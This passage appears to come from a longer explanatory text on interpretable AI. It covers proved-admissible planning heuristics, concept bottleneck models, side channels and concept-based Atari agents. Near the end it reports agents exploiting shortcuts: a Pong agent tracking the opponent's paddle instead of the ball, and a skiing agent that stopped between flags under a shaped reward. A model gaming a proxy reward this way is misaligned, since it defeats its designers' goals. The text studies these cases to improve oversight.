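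They call the principle of another evolved heuristic "difficult to parse". For each unmet goal, it multiplies a distance by one factor for the goal's place in a chain of dependencies and by another for the number of other variables involved, then adds several more terms. Each part is defined, but it is hard to say why the combination should work. This heuristic solved 333 tasks. A much simpler related heuristic, which multiplies each distance by one plus the number of variables it depends on and counts the unmet conditions of the next action, solved 306. The most readable of the three heuristics was the weakest, but the least readable came second, so performance did not rise steadily as readability fell.

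### Proofs that a heuristic never overestimates

The heuristics so far help a planner find a plan, but it may be longer than necessary. Planners use A* to find the lowest-cost plan. This search always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated remaining cost. A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost.

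A* can miss the lowest-cost plan when its heuristic overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose two routes each start with a step of cost 1, and the true remaining cost is then 2 on the first route and 3 on the second. If the heuristic estimates these remaining costs as 5 and 3, the estimated totals are 6 and 4. A* then follows the second route and returns a plan of cost 4, although the first route has a total cost of 3.

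Testing cannot rule out such errors in every state of every task. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, therefore had an AI coding agent write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible. They used Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The proof has to establish two facts. The estimate is 0 in every goal state, and no action a, leading from state s to state s′ at cost c(a), lowers the estimate by more than it costs:

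$$h(s) \le c(a) + h(s')$$

Applying this inequality to each action of any plan from s₀ to a goal state sₙ gives

$$h(s_0) \le c(a_1) + h(s_1) \le \dots \le c(a_1) + \dots + c(a_n) + h(s_n)$$

The last term is 0, so the estimate at the start cannot exceed the cost of any plan, including the lowest-cost one.

The heuristic for Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers, shows how this works. Every action costs 1, and the estimate is

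$$h = 2W + R + F$$

W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number aboard, and F is the number of floors, other than the current one, where the lift must still pick up or drop off someone. A waiting passenger needs two actions, to board and to leave, and a passenger aboard needs only one, to leave. No action can lower the estimate by more than 1, because each one either moves the lift to at most one required floor or lets one passenger board or leave.

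Suppose the lift is at floor 1. One passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, and another from 5 to 3. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes 7 actions, one more than the estimate, because the lift has to visit one floor twice and the formula counts each floor only once.

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way path, collects single-use spanners, and tightens nuts at a gate. Suppose there are three loose nuts, the gate is five steps away, and the worker has one spanner and can pick up two more on the way. LeanPlan's heuristic adds three actions for tightening, two for collecting spanners and five for walking, which gives the correct total of 10. DeepSeek R1's function from the 2025 study counts the walk separately for each nut, which gives 6 + 7 + 7 = 20. Both functions are readable, and the older one solved 70 of 90 tasks despite overestimating, but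 A* is not guaranteed to find the shortest plan with it.

The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a heuristic and a valid proof in all 13 domains tested, averaging $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. With five minutes of computing time per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 tasks in ten established domains, while Scorpion, the leading conventional planner for finding optimal plans, solved 221. The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 additional tasks, because LeanPlan's heuristic detects when the worker has walked past too many spanners to finish. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten domains. In three new domains that could not have been in the language model's public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

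### What a proof adds to reading

Someone who reads the Miconic formula can probably convince themselves that it never overestimates. This is harder to check for the Sokoban heuristic, which is for a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. The heuristic takes the larger of two bounds. The first adds up the pushes each box needs and the robot's first walk to a box, and the second counts the moves and pushes for the single box that needs the most. A reader could easily overlook an arrangement where the robot's walking or a box already in place makes the heuristic overestimate. The Lean proof covers every such arrangement, in mazes of any size, and applies to the code that the planner runs.

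A heuristic with a valid proof is just as safe to use with A* if its formula is unreadable. A readable structure still seems to help with finding proofs, since the proof for Miconic goes through the formula term by term, using how much each action can change each count. Existing methods for neural heuristics offer statistical guarantees, which allow some overestimates.

A heuristic that always returns 0 is easy to prove admissible but gives the search no guidance, so the researchers accepted a heuristic only if it also did well on the training tasks. The bound also limits error in only one direction. A heuristic that underestimates costs overestimates values, which would mislead an agent that simply moved to the state with the highest estimated value. A* can tolerate these overestimates because it returns a plan only when no other route could have a lower cost.

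The proofs also depend on assumptions about the tasks, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it uses a heuristic. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks for violating them, and one of the checks revealed an error in the public training tasks, where a tile with a robot on it was also marked as free. No similar check can confirm that the formal description of a domain matches the real lift or warehouse. If the description leaves out a weight limit, LeanPlan can prove that a plan is optimal even though the real lift could not carry it out.

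## What is a concept bottleneck, and how much accuracy does it cost?

A planning heuristic can count waiting passengers because the task description lists them, but an x-ray is only a grid of pixels. A readable value function for images must first turn those pixels into named facts. A concept bottleneck model does this with a neural network that predicts a fixed list of concepts. A second part of the model then computes the answer from those predictions alone. If the answer is a score for how good or bad a situation is, the model is a value function built from named terms.

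The best-known experiments found no loss of accuracy on knee x-rays and a loss of 2 to 7 percentage points on bird photographs. The loss can be far larger when the list of concepts leaves out something important.

### Two parts and three ways to train them

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea of recognising things through named attributes. Systems from 2009 had done this for faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them, which created the impression that readable concepts reduce accuracy. To build a concept bottleneck model, an engineer resizes one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. Only the training images need concept labels.

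Call the input x, the true concepts c and the true answer y. The first part of the model, g, predicts the concepts, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from them, so the output is f(g(x)). Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer. Independent training fits the two parts separately:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i),\,c_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i),\,y_i)$$

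Here f learns from the true concepts, although in use it will receive predicted ones. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions, so f can learn to rely less on concepts that g often gets wrong:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \left[\, L_Y(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i),\,c_i) \,\right]$$

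The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy can be traded for a better answer. Suppose a change to the network lowers the answer error by 0.02 and raises the concept error by 0.1. Training favors this change when λ = 0.01, because the total falls by 0.019, but not when λ = 1, because the total rises by 0.08. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose units need not match any concept. As λ grows very large, joint training becomes equivalent to sequential training.

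### Knee x-rays and birds

The x-ray task was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points and ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird task was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For joint training, Koh and his colleagues chose a λ of 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The x-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, measured in grades.

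| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On x-rays, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the standard network. On birds, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two were 6.5 and 6.8 points higher.

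The standard network was not trained on the concept labels, however, so the network in the last row is a fairer comparison. It also learned to predict the concepts, but its answer did not have to pass through them. Against that network, the joint bottleneck's accuracy loss on birds rises to 3.7 points, while the best x-ray results remain practically tied.

The bird models calculated each species' score as a weighted sum of the concepts. The x-ray models combined the concepts with a small three-layer network, which is harder to interpret. Replacing that network with a weighted sum left the accuracy about the same.

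### Why a bottleneck can help

A bottleneck limits what the model has to learn. With about a quarter of the x-ray data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which d input numbers determine k concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and every relationship is linear with some random noise. With a large amount of data, the extra error that comes from having only a finite sample satisfies

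$$\frac{\text{extra error of independent bottleneck}}{\text{extra error of standard model}} \le 1 - s\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

Here s is the answer's share of the total noise variance, and the concepts account for the rest. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and nine times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, s is 0.9 and the ratio is at most 0.11. If the concepts have nine times as much noise as the answer, s is 0.1, the limit is 0.90 and the bottleneck may hardly help. The formula assumes that the concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, but in practice they often don't.

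A bottleneck can also protect against misleading patterns in the data. Koh's team pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. A concept such as black wings is shared by many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the background was a poor clue to it. The protection might not hold for other concepts or other changes in the data.

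### Correcting concepts by hand

If the model predicts a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept and let the model recompute the grade. Researchers call this an intervention. Koh and his colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

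For birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours. This also improved accuracy substantially, but it took several corrections, partly because they picked the groups at random. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and they assumed that all birds of a species look alike.

The most accurate model was not always the easiest to correct. When the researchers corrected all ten x-ray concepts, the independent bottleneck did best, because its second part had learned from true concepts. A joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse after corrections, because its second part had adapted to numbers that did not match the concepts well. A weighted sum for the second part also made x-ray corrections less effective, although it hardly changed accuracy before correction. For birds, a joint model that passed on probabilities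 instead of raw scores was easier to correct but misidentified 22.4 per cent of the birds, compared with 19.9 per cent for the raw-score version.

Researchers can also use probes to read concepts from a standard network after training, as they did with AlphaZero. In the bird experiment, probes got 9 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottlenecks. Even with an accurate probe, a user still does not know how to change one concept inside the network without changing others.

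### A missing concept limits accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition that a concept list has to meet. The list is complete if, once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost nothing about the answer Y:

$$I(Y;X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx 0$$

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured in bits, and I is the amount by which seeing the input reduces it. He gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Suppose there are 200 photographs and the only concepts are "fur" and "four legs":

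| Photographs | Fur | Four legs | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 lizards | no | yes | yes |
| 40 salamanders | no | yes | no |
| 100 dogs | yes | yes | no |

Lizards and salamanders have the same concepts, so the second part of the model must give them the same answer. Its best choice is to call every furless animal a reptile, which is right for 160 of the 200 photographs, or 80 per cent. In general, a model that receives only the true concepts can do no better than

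$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_c P(c)\, \max_y P(y \mid c)$$

Changing the weights in the second part or using a larger network there cannot raise this limit. A standard network could detect the scales from the pixels and classify every photograph correctly. The missing information about which animal is in the photograph is 0.97 bits for a furless animal and zero for a dog, or about 0.49 bits on average. Adding "scales" as a concept reduces the missing information to zero and raises the limit to 100 per cent, while adding "tail" changes nothing, because all three animals have one.

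The limit can fail through leakage when the concepts are predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. For example, if the network gives "fur" a probability of 0.01 for lizards and 0.02 for salamanders, the second part can use that difference to tell them apart, even though the difference has nothing to do with fur.

### How far accuracy falls with fewer concepts

To measure the effect of an incomplete list, Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottleneck models on the bird photographs with different numbers of concepts. Accuracy fell as he removed concepts, and it fell more with independent training than with methods that allow more leakage. With 22 of the 112 concepts, the independent bottleneck identified only 47.6 per cent of the birds. Its second part learns from true yes-or-no concepts, so it cannot learn to use small differences between predicted probabilities. In joint training, the error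 in the final answer also adjusts the first part, which can then encode the missing information in those probabilities.

Even the full list of 112 concepts is complete only because of how Koh's team prepared the labels. The original labels came from one person per photograph and contained many errors, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs were labeled "black wings", every crow received that label. Each species then had its own fixed pattern of concepts, so the pattern was enough to identify the species.

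Labels for individual photographs contain much less information. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the human labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. A network that used only these concepts could do better, because the labels are noisy and it may detect degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, a joint bottleneck trained on the same kind of labels reached 58.2 per cent, and one trained on the species-wide labels reached 72.6 per cent. Much of the accuracy reported for this benchmark therefore probably comes from something other than the visible attributes named in the list. If so, the 2-to-7-point loss in the original experiment understates the accuracy lost by identifying birds from those attributes alone.

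### Side channels around the bottleneck

One remedy for an incomplete list is to let some information bypass the concepts. The second part then computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the list of predicted concepts and ψ(x) is a set of unnamed numbers. With 500 of these numbers added to the 22 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, almost 26 percentage points more than the independent bottleneck.

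Koh and his colleagues had already pointed out that the side channel may contain its own information about bone spurs, in which case correcting the named concept does not remove a mistaken bone spur from the calculation. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction no longer depends on concepts people understand. A survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), describes using adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the side channel.

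Espinosa Zarlenga found that large side channels can indeed make a model stop responding to corrections, and he proposes training the model to respond. His method adds a term for the error in the answer after every predicted concept has its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \,\right]$$

The side channel stays in place during this step, so the model learns to use the concepts as far as it can and the side channel for the rest. The 73.3 per cent model used this term. It responded well to corrections and predicted the concepts about as accurately as the independent bottleneck.

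He also compared the five largest weights for each species. The side-channel model and the independent bottleneck shared 4.3 of the five on average, nearly as many as two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that such a model is as interpretable by the usual measures as one without a side channel, and much more useful.

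This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their role. But we can learn little from the five largest weights about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The side channel accounts for most of the 26-point gain, and someone reading the concepts cannot tell what information produced it. That may be acceptable to a doctor who wants to correct a diagnosis, but someone checking a value function for unwanted goals would have to worry that one could be in the unnamed part.

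### Vectors instead of single numbers

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single score. In the usual version, the network produces one vector for "black wings" and another for "no black wings", and mixes them according to the probability that the wings are black. The second part of the network receives the mixture, which can also hold details such as the shade or pattern of the wing.

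Saralajew and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary joint bottleneck on the bird photographs. They also tested how well a simple classifier could predict from the visible concept scores alone.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from the visible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, species-wide labels | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Vector model, species-wide labels | 76.9% | 69.7% |
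| Ordinary bottleneck, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Vector model, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The vectors improve accuracy by 4 to 9 points, but the scores that a user sees are hardly more informative, and they are less informative when each photograph has its own labels. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* says the design keeps each concept's contribution separate. That may be right, but the "black wings" vector can contribute information that isn't about black wings, so the vectors work much like a side channel divided among the concepts.

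### Longer lists and opaque teachers

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, and people may not know in advance which concepts matter. Some newer methods therefore use a language model to generate the concepts and another large model to detect them in the images. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that in their developers' own tests, these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. They also need concepts that people can put into words, and a general model that can recognise them, which may be hard to find in specialised fields.

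Selecting concepts more carefully can close most of this gap. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that needs no human concept labels and keeps only the concepts that improve accuracy. On six image datasets, it mostly matched the accuracy of the opaque network it learned from. It came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. This is the strongest result here for small concept lists in image classification. However, at least three of the datasets have ten or fewer classes, which gives a short list fewer classes to tell apart.

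*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses an opaque network as a teacher. The part of the model that turns concepts into answers learns from the teacher's outputs as well as the correct labels. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent probability of showing a crow and 30 per cent of showing a raven, the bottleneck learns that the two look similar, which it could not learn from the label "crow" alone. This can help a model use its concepts better without adding unnamed units, but a strict bottleneck still cannot distinguish lizards from salamanders if their concepts are identical.

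### Language models with concept layers

Listing a complete set of concepts is especially hard for text, because a language model has to handle almost any subject. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several text classifiers whose concepts come from language models, and proposes a network that learns its own concept dimensions at several layers. This network doesn't need a list, but someone still has to work out what each dimension means. *Concept Layers* (2025) instead inserts layers of named concepts into an existing language model and reports that the model keeps its performance.

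The company Guide Labs built a much larger example from scratch and announced it in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B*. The model has about eight billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the team labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts.

Before the model chooses its next words, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

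$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two leave out. The score for each possible word is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it divides exactly into contributions from the three parts, much as Stockfish's printout divided a chess score into terms.

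The three parts always add up to the original state, so this layer does not block any information. ε acts as a side channel, and training only discourages the model from using it by switching it off at random. The researchers kept ε after testing a smaller model without it. That model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation from four, levelled off at 31 per cent instead of 36. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

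By Guide Labs' measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 88 per cent of the contributions to a prediction in the finished model, so named concepts alone must account for less.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged 57.8 per cent. Steerling-8B beat two of the older models, LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). Both wins depend on one test of school mathematics, where Steerling-8B scored 44.4 per cent and the two older models scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, it would be slightly behind both. Steerling-8B had scored only 14.0 on the test before a final stage of training that included much more mathematics, so the comparison reflects training data as much as the use of concepts.

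Guide Labs also ran a better-controlled experiment, training small models with and without the concept layer on the same data. As training compute increased, the models with the layer improved at least as fast as the others, which suggests that the layer does not reduce performance more in larger models. Part of their faster improvement is an artefact, because the concept layer's share of the parameters falls from 89 per cent in the smallest models to 4 per cent at eight billion parameters. The largest of these paired models used less than a two-hundredth of Steerling-8B's training compute, so the result for large models is an extrapolation.

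### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, arguing that a dataset usually allows many different models to predict almost equally well. If that set of models is large, it probably includes one simple enough to understand, and the remaining task is to find it. Guide Labs' report cites later research that found such sets to be large in practice.

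The x-ray experiment supports her view. Radiologists use the ten concepts to set the grade, so the list contains nearly everything the model needs, and requiring the model to use it doesn't reduce its accuracy. The *AnyBottle* results suggest that short lists can also be enough for some ordinary image tasks. With the bird labels, researchers could compare the named attributes with the photographs and discover how poorly they matched, much as reading the results exposed faulty data in her work on New York's electrical grid.

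Rudin's argument is weaker when the concept list is fixed and incomplete. The set of accurate models may be very large, but a strict bottleneck with 22 bird concepts excludes all of them. People can add concepts, as Rudin would presumably recommend, but for open-ended text even 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones were not enough to replace the remainder. The evidence so far therefore supports her claim for tasks where experts already reason from a short list of attributes, but not for general language models.

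Even without a loss of accuracy, a bottleneck only partly meets her standard. A doctor can check how much the x-ray model's grade depends on a bone spur, but the network that detects the spur in the image is still opaque.

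## How much reward does an agent lose when it must decide through named concepts?

In Atari games, agents that decide through named concepts have mostly scored about as well as ordinary networks when they received the exact positions of the objects on the screen. In some games, they have scored much lower when they had to detect the objects themselves or when their concepts left out something the task required. A small fault in the concepts can do more damage in an agent than in a concept bottleneck that grades x-rays, because an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row and each one affects which situations it meets next.

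### A limit on the loss

The possible loss depends on which states the concepts fail to tell apart. An action value Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If two states have the same concept values, the agent has to treat them alike. Let ε be a limit on how far the action values of any two such states differ:

$$\max_a \left| Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

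Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, apply a theorem that Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman published in 2016. If V* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c the value of the policy that sees only the concepts, then

$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

To see where this limit comes from, suppose the agent learns one estimate per action for each group of merged states, and D is the largest error in any estimate. Averaging over a group can add up to ε to the error for any one state. Each estimate also includes the discounted value of the next state, which is itself estimated and can add up to γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

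The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. At worst, it overestimates that action by D and underestimates the best one by D, so a decision can cost up to 2D. It may pay this cost at every step, and the discounted sum of a constant cost is that cost divided by 1 − γ. With ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Quantity | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in an estimate | 0.1 | 1 |
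| Largest cost of one decision | 0.2 | 2 |
| Largest total loss | 2 | 200 |
| Highest possible return if each reward is between 0 and 1 | 10 | 100 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent keeps at least 8 of a possible 10 points. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari games, the limit on the loss is twice the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point at γ = 0.99 would require an ε of 0.00005 or less.

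Part of this weakness comes from learning the estimates within the merged groups. Exact action values are rarely available, but an agent that averaged them over each group would have errors of at most ε. Its total loss would then be at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 and 2 in the two cases.

### Four states and two concepts

Raman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four states in a ring. The agent can stay or move one place left or right. It earns 1 point for each step it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing otherwise. The designer may give it only one yes-or-no concept, either "the state's number is even" or "the state's number is divisible by 3".

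With the concept "even", the agent can stay in the odd states and move out of the even ones, which is the best possible policy. With "divisible by 3", it can recognise state 3 and stay there, but it has to use the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. The best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. If it moves right, it leaves state 1 although staying would earn a point every step. Its return from there is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, compared with 10 for staying. For γ = 0.9, the returns are:

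| Starting state | Concept "even" | Concept "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

These averages match the 9.5 and 9.1 that Raman and colleagues report. The two concepts are equally easy to understand, but only "even" separates the states that require different actions.

The example also shows how loose the limit is. States 1 and 3 have identical action values, as do states 2 and 4, so ε is 0 for "even" and the limit correctly predicts no loss. For "divisible by 3", staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 and the limit is 380, but the true loss is never more than 0.9. The limit ranks the two concepts correctly, but its size is almost useless for estimating how much reward the agent will lose.

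### Choosing the concepts automatically

Raman and colleagues' algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), uses this ranking to pick a few concepts from a long list. It needs a trained agent and estimates of its action values. For every pair of states the agent has visited, DRS calculates the largest difference in action value. It then searches for the set of k concepts that minimises the sum of these differences over pairs of states with identical descriptions. The set must also distinguish the two states in at least 75 per cent of the pairs where the trained agent acts differently.

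The researchers proved that one version of the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε. The proof requires a constraint that they dropped in the experiments because it made the CartPole agent perform worse. The proof therefore doesn't cover the tested version, which is supported only by its experimental results.

DRS, a method for selecting concepts, was tested in five environments, including CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The concepts were thresholds on measurements, such as whether a ball's horizontal speed is below −1, and DRS could keep a quarter of them. With perfectly accurate concepts, its agents earned 159 per cent more reward than those using the best rival selection method in CartPole, 44 per cent more in insulin dosing, 28 per cent more in the grid world MiniGrid and 5 per cent more in the game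 Boxing. In Pong, DRS did poorly with perfect concepts but well when a network had to predict them from images.

In MiniGrid, DRS consistently kept concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the other methods left out. An agent that can only turn or walk forward needs to know its direction, so a designer can check this choice using common sense.

These percentages compare ways of choosing concepts, so they do not show how much reward an agent loses because of the bottleneck. Scores on a scale from the lowest possible reward (0) to the highest (100) are more informative. In CartPole, agents with two concepts scored at most 38, and agents with three concepts that were 95 per cent accurate scored 77. In MiniGrid, 95 per cent accuracy was enough for a score of 93.

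The CartPole loss probably comes from reducing the measurements to two or three yes-or-no facts. In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) trained a CartPole decision tree that uses the measurements as numbers. The training pushed each branching point to depend mainly on a few measurements. In a representative run, the tree succeeded in every test episode, although Yang trained only two agents per task.

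DRS can also replace manual concept selection for image classifiers. Starting from all 312 concepts in the bird dataset, it chose the same 112 that people had chosen by hand. This is weak evidence for the main idea behind DRS, because picking the concepts that vary most between photographs gave the same list.

### One wrong concept in one state

The guarantee so far assumes that the agent perceives its concepts correctly. Raman and colleagues also proved that if each concept can be wrong in even one state, an adversary can choose errors that make ε as large as possible. The adversary takes the two states whose action values differ most and, for each concept that distinguishes them, flips that concept's value in one of the two. The states then have identical descriptions, however many concepts there are.

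In the ring, making the concept "even" wrong in state 1 alone lowers the agent's average return from 9.5 to 9.07. States 1, 2 and 4 then all appear even and only state 3 appears odd, so the agent has exactly the same information as with "divisible by 3". In a task with a million states, a concept that was wrong in only one state would still be 99.9999 per cent accurate.

This is a worst-case result. If the agent rarely visits the affected state, its average reward barely changes. But the result means that high accuracy on each concept can't by itself guarantee good decisions.

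Random errors are easier to handle. If a concept differs between two states and a network predicts it with 95 per cent accuracy, the two predictions still differ with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. With two such concepts and independent errors, at least one prediction differs with probability 0.991. A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, therefore tends to choose sets in which several concepts separate the same important states. These sets are larger because some concepts are included only in case others are mispredicted.

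People can also correct concepts while the agent is running. When the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts, agents with DRS concepts earned 87 per cent more reward than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40 per cent more in CartPole, but only 4 per cent more in Pong and 0.5 per cent more in Boxing.

### Nine Atari games

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) directly compares ordinary networks with concept agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A program reads the position, size and colour of each object from the game's memory. Fixed formulas then calculate relations such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of comparisons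 that ends in an action.

The ordinary network learned from the screen image. All agents trained on 20 million frames per game, and each score is the average of three training runs. In the guided version of SCoBots, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and added rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing.

| Game | Random play | Human | Ordinary network | SCoBots, all concepts | SCoBots, guided |
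|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
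| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

With all concepts available, SCoBots scored higher than the network in seven games, tied in Skiing and scored slightly lower in Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with ordinary networks in every game, but the guided version clearly fell short in Boxing, scoring 69.0 against the network's 90.3. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions, speeds and velocities from the guided version for that game, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving. This probably explains most of the 28-point drop from the version with all concepts.

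SCoBots have an important advantage in the comparison because they receive exact object positions, which the network has to work out from pixels. The network was also unusually weak in some games, scoring 790 in Kangaroo and 2,127 in Asterix. The same kind of network scored 13,297 and 10,433 in those games on an older version of the environment, which does not randomly repeat actions. Other training settings differed too, but the lower scores evidently aren't the best an ordinary network can do.

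The choice of concepts mattered more for the decision tree than for the neural network it came from. Without the calculated relations, the trees did worse in six games, while the neural version was significantly worse only in Seaquest. A neural network's hidden layers can calculate a distance from two positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time can't. Similarly, in Tetris, a weighted sum needed better features than a network did.

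### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One agent's decision tree compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 test frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

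Delfosse and his colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The scores of both SCoBots and the ordinary networks fell to about the level of random play. Earlier maps of which pixels mattered to the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the networks had appeared to base their moves on the relevant objects.

The researchers fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agent could play against the invisible opponent, and it scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. Reading the tree had revealed a serious fault that the score didn't show, and fixing it didn't reduce the reward. The test with the invisible opponent could have revealed the same fault in the ordinary network, but the researchers thought of it because they had read the tree. Removing one object from a network that learns from pixels would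 also have been much harder.

### Extra rewards made from concepts

The guided agents' extra rewards are weighted sums of named quantities, such as the distance to an object. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The ordinary network and the unguided SCoBots never completed the level. An extra reward for moving towards the baby led the guided agent to complete the level, and its game score also rose.

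Skiing gives its large reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the game, so agents struggle to learn which actions earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. When they added a term for speed, the agent kept skiing, and its score rose from −23,004 to −6,530. Both terms were easy to read, but the researchers hadn't foreseen from the distance term that the agent would stop.

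### Detecting the objects from pixels

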